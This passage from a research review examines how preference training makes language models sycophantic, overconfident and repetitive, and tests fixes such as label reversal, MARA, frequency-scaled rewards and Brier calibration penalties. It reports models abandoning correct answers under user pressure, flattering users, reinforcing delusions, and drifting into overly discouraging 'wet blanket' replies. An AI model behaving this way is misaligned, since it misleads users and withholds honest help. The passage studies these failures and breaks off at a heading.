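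That rise may not be a failure. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models already chose it less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose it even less. If a flawless rater would also choose it less often than people did, a reward model that disagrees with people about flattery could be an improvement, but we can't tell from this measure whether it is.

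Another weakness of the method is that it added flattery only to answers that had already lost their comparison, so a reward model could rank the new pairs correctly without learning anything about flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested only the reward models, so the effect on an assistant trained with those models is unknown.

### Reversing the preferred answers

Blank, Ying and colleagues came much closer to the ideal experiment in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of 11 challenges that named no other answer, such as "Are you sure?" or a demand that the model correct itself. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after DPO.

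Nearly half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs come from a heuristic called delta learning, in which nobody judges individual answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every preferred answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on only these pairs, the sycophancy rate was 35% (38% in the paper's detailed results). They then reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, and the rate fell to 0.6%.

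Both runs used the same starting model, objective and teachers, so the reversal is strong evidence that the data determined the direction of the effect, as we would expect if the feedback were the cause.

Reversing the labels is not a solution, though. The resulting model learned to imitate a much weaker one, and its accuracy on the full exam fell from about 58% to 39%, partly because it gave long answers that the test cut off. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model also gave in 82% of the time.

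A second model, Tülu 3, provides a less destructive comparison. Its official DPO data, which a GPT judge selected from the answers of many models, lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4 to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. DPO then raised the rate to 27.0%, and accuracy on the exam stayed about the same. (Their training settings may have differed from those of the official run.)

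### Why neutral answers can carry sycophancy

Delta learning gives the reward a simple form. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier C is than R to write an answer. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

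where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two teachers give the answer. Training makes an answer more common if C gives it more often than R does. Behavior that the teachers share cancels out.

Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so giving in is one of the differences between them. The formula also explains how a student can become more sycophantic than the teacher it learns to prefer, as happened here. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, and almost none of the training prompts contained a challenge to an earlier answer. The student must have learned to resemble C more and R less in general, then carried this over to conversations unlike its training data.

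Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six of the pairs show both the strength of this explanation and its limits:

| Preferred teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
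| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The Olmo 2 pairs support Blank and colleagues' account, since the smaller model is more sycophantic and preferring its answers produced the more sycophantic student. The last two rows don't fit, because Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring the 14B model's answers nearly doubled the student's rate from the original 12.5%. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models, perhaps the stronger model's greater readiness to revise its work, probably also makes the student more likely to give in.

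### Whether sycophancy is a feature of the method

Blank and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the method itself" and not an external side effect of learning from preferences. As evidence, they report training Olmo 3 on its full set of DPO pairs with six other objectives that contrast preferred and rejected answers. All six produced sycophancy rates between 32 and 45%, at least as high as DPO's. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to only 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

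These results show that contrastive objectives transfer more sycophancy from this dataset than imitation does, but they don't show that such objectives create it. Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophancy, and Tülu 3's official pairs reduced it. Neither would be expected if the objectives created it. A contrastive objective amplifies whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, and in most of these datasets one difference was a tendency to give in. By the flawless-feedback test, this sycophancy is feedback-caused, because a flawless reward would favor keeping a correct answer.

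However, the fault lies in what the student model inferred from the labels, not in any rater's preference for agreement. Even if the bigger model's answer is better in nearly every pair, labels that favor it can still teach the student the bigger model's bad habits.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from this stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, seem to contradict all this. They tested three open models, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

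Both teams tested the same Olmo 3 models, so their results can go in one table:

| Test | Source | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a challenge that names no answer | Blank and colleagues | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Gives in to a challenge that names a wrong answer | Blank and colleagues | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Abandons a right answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
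| Sides with the user's stated opinion | Yang and colleagues | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | Yang and colleagues | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The disagreement is mostly about which behavior to measure. DPO made a large difference only under the mildest pressure, which the model had usually resisted before. On the other tests, the model already gave in most of the time before DPO. Reports that DPO more than doubles sycophancy and that it adds two to four points can therefore both be correct for the same model.

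Yao, Parihar and colleagues found a similar split in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model they tested gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The base models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every model with further training did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones. Preference data could therefore greatly affect whether a model gives in to objections but have little effect on the weight it gives to claims in the prompt.

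Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. The four highest-scoring datasets were all for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which Olmo 3 saw about 17 times as many examples as in DPO. They note that a high score only suggests a causal role. Other models wrote many of these fine-tuning examples after their own preference training, so some of the sycophancy could still have come from the preference data used to train those models.

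The table shows that siding with the user's opinion rose by almost 12 points during RLVR, which uses no preference pairs. Neither explanation easily accounts for this increase.

### Why filtering the pairs failed

Blank and colleagues looked for preference pairs that taught Olmo 3 to give in to false objections, because if a few thousand such pairs were the cause, deleting them should solve the problem. They found none. Only 4% of the data were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 of those, and the preferred answer never gave in to a false objection.

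An AI judge then scored how far each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, mixed pairs like these should make a model less sycophantic. The scores are also evidence against a subtler explanation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested for other datasets, that models learn to agree from cases in which the user is right. The agreeing answer was preferred in 87% of the mixed pairs in which the user's belief was true, but in only about a third of all mixed pairs.

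Next, Blank and colleagues tried a filter that doesn't depend on reading the answers. They measured how the model's internal activity changed between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

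Experiments with smaller datasets help explain why. Blank and colleagues trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs:

| Number of pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the official DPO model, which trained on about 260,000, so removing 60,000 from the full dataset leaves far more than enough. If every pair contributes a little, a better ranking also won't help much, because the top-ranked pairs are hardly worse than the bottom-ranked ones. Results from another selection method support this. Training on the 25,000 pairs it rated most likely to teach the model to give in produced about as much sycophancy as training on 25,000 random pairs, although the method did work on a different dataset.

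Flawed feedback can therefore cause a side effect that no filter can remove. The sycophancy came from an average difference between the two teacher models' answers, so it disappears when the teachers swap roles but survives the removal of almost any particular set of pairs. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or having a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. Either would probably help, but neither is guaranteed to work. Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised the sycophancy rate to 21.1%, and pairs from the closely matched Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B raised it to 24.5%. A developer would do better to train a trial model on a sample of the pairs and challenge its answers, since even 20,000 pairs produced a measurable increase in sycophancy.

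## Experiments that change the objective

Researchers have also kept the feedback or the task the same and changed what training maximizes. Several of these changes restored variety or calibration, but they usually reduced accuracy or applied less widely. One change reduced sycophancy, but it relied on a classifier trained to recognize sycophantic answers.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

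GX-Chen and colleagues, who blame the optimum itself for mode collapse in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, looked for rewards that would make the optimum more varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), handles each batch of answers as follows:

1. Choose a threshold that separates good answers from the rest. If the reward has no natural threshold, use a high percentile of the batch's rewards.
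2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference model is most likely to give. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with the value below.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

A good answer gets a larger bonus the less often the reference model gives it. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus contributes a factor of 1/π_ref(y), which cancels π_ref(y) and makes all good answers equally likely.

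The bonus can be tiny. If the reference model gives two correct answers 90% and 10% of the time and β is 0.01, the rarer answer needs only 0.022 more reward to become as likely as the other.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on the task in which Qwen2.5-3B picks 1 or 2 at random, where ordinary training had almost always settled on one number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. They also repeated their chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B:

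| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a second reward model | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA lowered reward only slightly, and the second reward model, which was not used in training, scored its answers higher. The gain in variety is less impressive. The standard error on each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain looks like more than chance. Variety in meaning stayed below its starting level.

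A possible reason, based on the formula, is that MARA makes exact texts, rather than ideas, equally likely, so an idea with a thousand good phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. At the optimum, an answer's quality also doesn't affect its probability once it passes the threshold, so a developer who sets the threshold too low gets more mediocre answers.

### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

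Inverse probability scaling, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts rewards by outcome rather than by text. Training samples a group of answers to the same prompt, counts how often each outcome occurs, and divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group. Suppose 12 of 16 answers reach outcome A and 4 reach outcome B, and both outcomes are correct, with a reward of 1. Each A answer then receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B answer receives 1/0.25, or 4. Both outcomes receive 16 in total, so the more common one no longer gets more credit for being common.

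Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. They compared it with ordinary GRPO and with FlowRL, another method meant to preserve variety, using the same rewards and number of samples. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
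| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, but they depend on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations on this task, and the best, with groups of 16 answers and a floor of 0.2 on the estimated share, found 43.9% of the solutions. The floor stops rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards. Groups of four found only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO, and groups of 32 with the same floor found 25.6%.

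The method also needs a way to tell when two answers reach the same outcome. This is easy for a graph but hard for bedtime stories, because someone would first have to decide which stories count as the same. If every story in a group counts as a different outcome, the method multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and GRPO's usual rescaling cancels the change.

In theory, inverse probability scaling makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers earn zero. With a learned reward, it could be wasteful. If one excellent answer earned a reward of 1 and ten mediocre ones earned 0.3 each, the excellent answer would appear only a quarter of the time.

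Both papers also trained models to propose drug molecules, using the same two tasks and the same baseline algorithm, REINVENT. At the lower of two quality thresholds, MARA increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by about 4% on each task. Inverse probability scaling increased it by 29% on one task and from about 1 to 1,478 on the other. The last comparison is suspicious because GX-Chen and colleagues found that REINVENT needed only about 1,430 evaluations to find 100 such molecules on that task, while Sinha and colleagues report that it found only about one in 5,000 evaluations. The two papers must have set up the baseline differently, so their methods' gains aren't comparable.

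Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, take a related approach called distribution-matching policy optimization. For each group of sampled answers, they build a target distribution in which each answer's share is proportional to its reward, then train the model toward it using an approximation of forward KL. They tested the method on optimization problems with many workable solutions but few near the best. Its solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and the gain on mathematical reasoning was 2.0%.

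These figures show that exploring more widely improved quality, but they don't measure how varied the final answers were. Li and colleagues attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that ordinary training minimizes. But their method changes the target as well as the direction, and GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that the target would matter more.

### Splitting the KL penalty in two

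The KL penalty does two jobs. It charges the model for giving answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and it rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

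where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their spread, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over those answers. Setting α equal to β gives back the ordinary objective. The new optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α, so increasing α has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a higher temperature. The usual temperature setting acts on one word at a time, and one odd word can make everything after it go wrong. When Slocum and colleagues asked an ordinary DPO model for two stories about a doctor, it named both doctors Amelia. At a word-level temperature of 1.4, one story turned into fragments of computer code. Their method varied the names and kept the sentences mostly readable.

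For a larger test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with word-level temperature, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried, although quality still fell as α rose.

Whether more variety helps depends on how many attempts the user can make. On easy and medium math problems, ordinary DPO did best. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the new objective beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher word-level temperature by 4%. With one attempt, the more varied models did worse because they gave their best guess less often.

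The same change improved calibration. DPO made a Mistral-7B model's option probabilities less well calibrated on two multiple-choice tests. Increasing α, with the same preference data, soon made them better calibrated than the starting model's, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the weight on entropy controls how extreme the probabilities become. But developers may not need to retrain for this benefit. When an answer is a single letter, whole-answer and word-level temperature are the same, so in theory they could get the same probabilities by adjusting an ordinary DPO model's temperature.

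### Fine-tuning toward a target amount of variety

The methods above try to increase variety, but models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) measures both problems with a collision ratio. Two independent answers to the same prompt collide if they match, and the ratio is the model's collision rate divided by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

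The study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on responses to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data the ratios for all four came close to 1 on every survey. On programming problems, where the study measured how similar two programs were in structure, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

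This works because supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, which reduces the KL divergence from the target to the model. The study proves that the gap between the model's collision rate and the target's is at most the square root of that divergence. For example, suppose people choose evenly among four answers, so that two of them agree 25% of the time. A model with a divergence of 0.01 must have a collision rate between 15% and 35%. With too little data, the model's collision rate can be too high or too low.

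This result is compatible with the Olmo 3 result, even though supervised fine-tuning there removed most of the Think line's variety. In both cases, fine-tuning moved the model toward the variety of its examples, and the Think line's examples came from two reasoning models. Restoring variety this way therefore requires a representative sample of answers from the target population, which preference comparisons don't supply.

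### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the reward in RLVR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence. The penalty for miscalibration therefore creates no incentive to give a clearly wrong answer with zero confidence. An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average when the stated confidence is also p. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the model would earn 0.36 for saying A with 60% confidence, 0.09 for saying B with 30%, and 0.01 for saying C with 10%.

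Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it would fail here because its penalty has no upper limit. If log loss replaced the Brier term, answer A with an honest 60% would earn −0.07 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

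Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
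| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer while getting 63% right. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar tests, the ECE was still high, at 0.21.

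RLCR also has the model reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to reason in the same way, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without that reasoning had an ECE of 0.09. The full method increased the average response length from 92 to 249 tokens, while the version without the extra reasoning used 113.

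A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and train a second one to predict when the first is right. On HotpotQA this worked nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07, but it did somewhat worse on the other tests and required running two large models.

### The cost in accuracy, and training confidence separately

Other teams have since trained models with RLCR and found a less consistent cost. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics, and Ma and colleagues trained one. The table compares each with a model trained only for correctness, averaged over mathematics tests, with both models stating their confidence:

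| Starting model | Source | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lee and Lee | 56.9% to 54.8% | 0.40 to 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and Lee | 66.6% to 66.0% | 0.32 to 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Lee and Lee | 59.5% to 52.1% | 0.35 to 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 57.4% to 56.5% | 0.37 to 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of about four points because they compare RLCR with a model that didn't have to state its confidence. Most of that difference comes from asking for a confidence at all, which lowered the correctness-only model's accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%. The loss was greater on hard problems, with accuracy falling from 40.0% to 32.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition.

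None of this contradicts the proof, which concerns the best possible model, not how training gets there. The reward suggests one reason why hard problems could suffer. A right answer with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², a wrong one earns −q², and the difference is 2q. If a model says it is 10% sure, being right earns it only 0.2 more than being wrong, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. The model gets the least encouragement on the problems where it most needs to improve. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which should offset part of this effect.)

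Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the reward for correctness only to the words of the solution and the reward for calibration only to the confidence stated after it. Their target for the confidence combines the share of all attempts at the question that were right with whether this particular attempt was right.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. RLCR had nearly the same ECE, 0.139, but a lower accuracy, 56.5%. When Ma and colleagues kept the new target but removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. The conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore seems to come largely from applying both rewards to the same words.

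The confidence reward still isn't a proper scoring rule, because it penalizes the absolute distance from the target. Suppose a model gets 60% of its attempts at a question right and can't tell which ones. If the target is the average of an attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right attempts, it is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the model's best policy is to claim 80% confidence. If the target were only the share of right attempts, the best policy would be to claim 60%, the true rate. But that version had a higher ECE in the experiments, 0.209, so the theory is a poor guide to which target works best.

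Lee and Lee also have the model rate its reasoning separately from its answer. They penalize it when the two ratings differ on a right answer and when it rates the reasoning behind a wrong answer highly. With the Llama model, this recovered about five of the seven points of accuracy lost to RLCR, and calibration improved slightly.

### Recalibrating a model after preference training

Many developers have only a model that has already been through preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tune such models on multiple-choice questions from a particular field, using log loss on the right answer and sometimes also on the words of the question. Across several models and methods of preference training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%.

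Xiao and colleagues call a model "calibratable" if it can in principle reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate, and "non-calibratable" if it can't. The threshold is the highest accuracy possible with an ECE of zero, and models below it are calibratable. They found that preference-trained models usually fall below the threshold, but that heavy fine-tuning for accuracy can push them past it. For models above the threshold, they add another term to the loss, which groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and pulls the confidence toward that accuracy.

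The threshold can't be a strict mathematical limit. A model that is right 80% of the time could keep all its answers, assign 80% probability to its chosen option every time, and have an ECE of zero on its confidence in those answers. The threshold is more useful as a description of what training achieves in practice. Xiao and colleagues say that it depends on the current state of language models and may rise as the models improve.

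This method adds questions with known answers, so it changes the data as well as the objective. It shows that developers can undo much of the damage with few resources, but provides little evidence about what caused it.

### Why reducing sycophancy takes a detector

MARA needs only a reward and the reference model's probabilities. The Brier penalty needs only the model's stated confidence and the answer key that RLVR already uses. Sycophancy is harder to penalize because it can't be detected from probabilities alone. "Yes, that's right" is a good answer to a user who says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a sycophantic one to a user who says it is Sydney. Penalizing only the sycophantic answer requires information about both whether the model agreed and whether the user was wrong.

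Papadatos and Freedman faced this problem when they built the classifier whose score they subtracted from the reward. Their first dataset, of opinions about language research, would on its own have taught the classifier to penalize any agreement. They therefore added movie reviews that were clearly positive or negative, and labeled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant got the review wrong. They also left out reviews that a language model misjudged when the user gave no opinion. Two further sets of open-ended questions brought the total to about 400 examples. The classifier was right on 94% of the examples held out for testing.

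Even an accurate detector can penalize a lot of justified agreement, because users are often right. Suppose a model agrees with 100 users, 80 of whom are right. A detector that catches 90% of unwarranted agreement but also flags 10% of justified agreement would penalize 18 unwarranted agreements and 8 justified ones. Almost a third of its penalties would discourage the model from agreeing with something true.

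The corrected reward reduced sycophancy in the poem test, but Papadatos and Freedman did not report whether the model's feedback was as useful as before. Their measure could also miss some flattery, since a model that lavishly praised every poem, whatever the user thought of it, would count as not sycophantic.

In a less prominent experiment in the same paper, Papadatos and Freedman repeated the test with Starling-RM, another reward model, trained entirely on AI judgments. Selecting answers with its ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Yet a model trained with reinforcement learning against Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. Selection and training also changed sycophancy in different directions with Claude 2's reward model.

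Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward could equally count as a change to the objective or a correction to the feedback. The optimum depends only on the total reward, so it would be the same if raters had marked down the sycophantic answers themselves. The detector adds information the original reward lacked about which agreement is unwarranted.

### Whether a successful repair reveals the cause

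RLCR shows that a repair can succeed without identifying the cause of a problem. On HotpotQA, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03. But ECE was 0.53 in the pretrained model, before any reward training, and training for correctness alone had lowered it to 0.37. So most of the overconfidence that RLCR's Brier penalty removed was there from the start. The evidence that reward training causes harm comes from the other tests, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 under the correctness-only reward, and it doesn't depend on RLCR's results.

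MARA's results in chat are ambiguous for a different reason. The learned reward may contain typicality bias. MARA overwrites the reward of every good answer, so it would remove that bias along with any narrowing that the objective caused.

The HypoSpace results are better evidence against the objective, because no raters were involved and both methods used the same rewards. Under GRPO the model found only a small share of the valid solutions, and dividing the reward by frequency raised that share a great deal. But dividing by frequency changes both the ideal distribution and the updates that lead to it. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the ideal distribution. When valid solutions earn equal rewards, however, the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe may explain more of it.

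Changing the objective without adding information about who is right can reduce sycophancy slightly where the feedback is wrong but increase it where the feedback is right. Suppose that only one agreeing answer and one correction are possible in the earlier worked example with β = 0.1. The ordinary optimum agrees 65% of the time when the feedback wrongly favors agreement by a reward gap of +0.2, and 3% of the time when it rightly favors correction, with a gap of −0.2. Doubling the weight on entropy, as Slocum and colleagues' method allows, spreads out the answers, so agreement falls from 65% to 58% in the first case but rises from 3% to 16% in the second.

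## The record of deployed models

Released models now seldom give up a correct answer just because a user challenges it, so this form of sycophancy has largely faded. Another form, praise that depends on what the user likes, has grown stronger. Models still give the same few answers to many open-ended requests, and developers publish too little about calibration to show whether it has improved. This record is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because companies change many things between releases and seldom disclose them all.

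### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, is the best-documented case of a company making a deployed model more sycophantic. According to the company's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

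The theory explains how a modest change of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal has a reward gap of −0.1, so it favors correcting the user, and the thumbs signal has a gap of +0.3. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.02. At 30% it is +0.02. With β = 0.01, a model that started out agreeing with a false claim 20% of the time would agree 3% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. (These numbers are invented, but any mixture of opposed signals has such a tipping point.)

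OpenAI's checks included automated evaluations, A/B tests that compare how users respond to two versions of a model, and informal "vibe checks" in which people try the model and look for problems the other tests miss. None of these checks stopped the release. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Testing each change separately can't detect a problem that comes from combining them. An A/B test that measures how much users like the answers also shares the bias of the thumbs ratings, so a more flattering model will score better.

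The rollback shows that something in the update was harmful, but not which part, since OpenAI withdrew all the changes together. Nor does it show that the earlier GPT-4o was free of sycophancy. OpenAI attributes the added sycophancy to what the reward favored. If OpenAI is right, flawed feedback was the cause. Its explanation also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts favor agreement more than independent raters do. A proper test would have trained the same model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, keeping everything else, including memory, the same.

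### Sycophancy in later models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, compared ChatGPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5, in the chat interface that ordinary users see. It found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic, escalated less and reinforced delusions less, but still behaved badly at substantial rates.

Most other evidence about new models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a release. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly.

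We would expect this if some of the improvement came from making the model less agreeable in general, rather than better at recognizing when agreement is justified. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 40% of users who are wrong, and further training lowers those rates to 80% and 20%. A test of only mistaken users would show sycophancy falling by half, but would not show that the model now contradicts another 10% of correct users. Reporting both kinds of error, as Anthropic did here, makes such a tradeoff easier to spot.

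The size of an improvement can also be hard to interpret. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Anthropic's scores from Petri 2.0, its open-source tool for auditing behavior. The scores run from 1 to 10, with lower being better, and reflect both how often a behavior occurs and how severe it is. If the published figure is an average over conversations, a score of 1.8 could mean that 80% of conversations were very slightly sycophantic and scored 2, or that 10% were severely sycophantic and scored 9, with the rest scoring 1 in either case. The second model would be much more dangerous for a user with delusions.

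On this scale, Opus 4.7 scored about the same on average as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. However, Anthropic's expert testers reported after manual testing that it was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback."

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results on user wellbeing and bias broadly similar to those of Opus 5, and slightly more even-handed answers to political prompts. These results don't measure sycophancy. A model could treat both political sides equally and still be sycophantic if it praised left-wing arguments to left-wing users and right-wing arguments to right-wing users.

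Tests by outsiders suggest that models have become better at resisting pressure, though not everywhere. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical prompts on models from four years of releases. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended mostly on its generation, while how it did so depended on its developer. The first result could mean that the whole industry worked on the problem, or that more capable models are harder to talk out of a right answer.

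Some models still give in to repeated pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Across the seven models, the share of responses that affirmed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim, so a test that stopped after one challenge could have recorded either answer.

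### The Stanford retest

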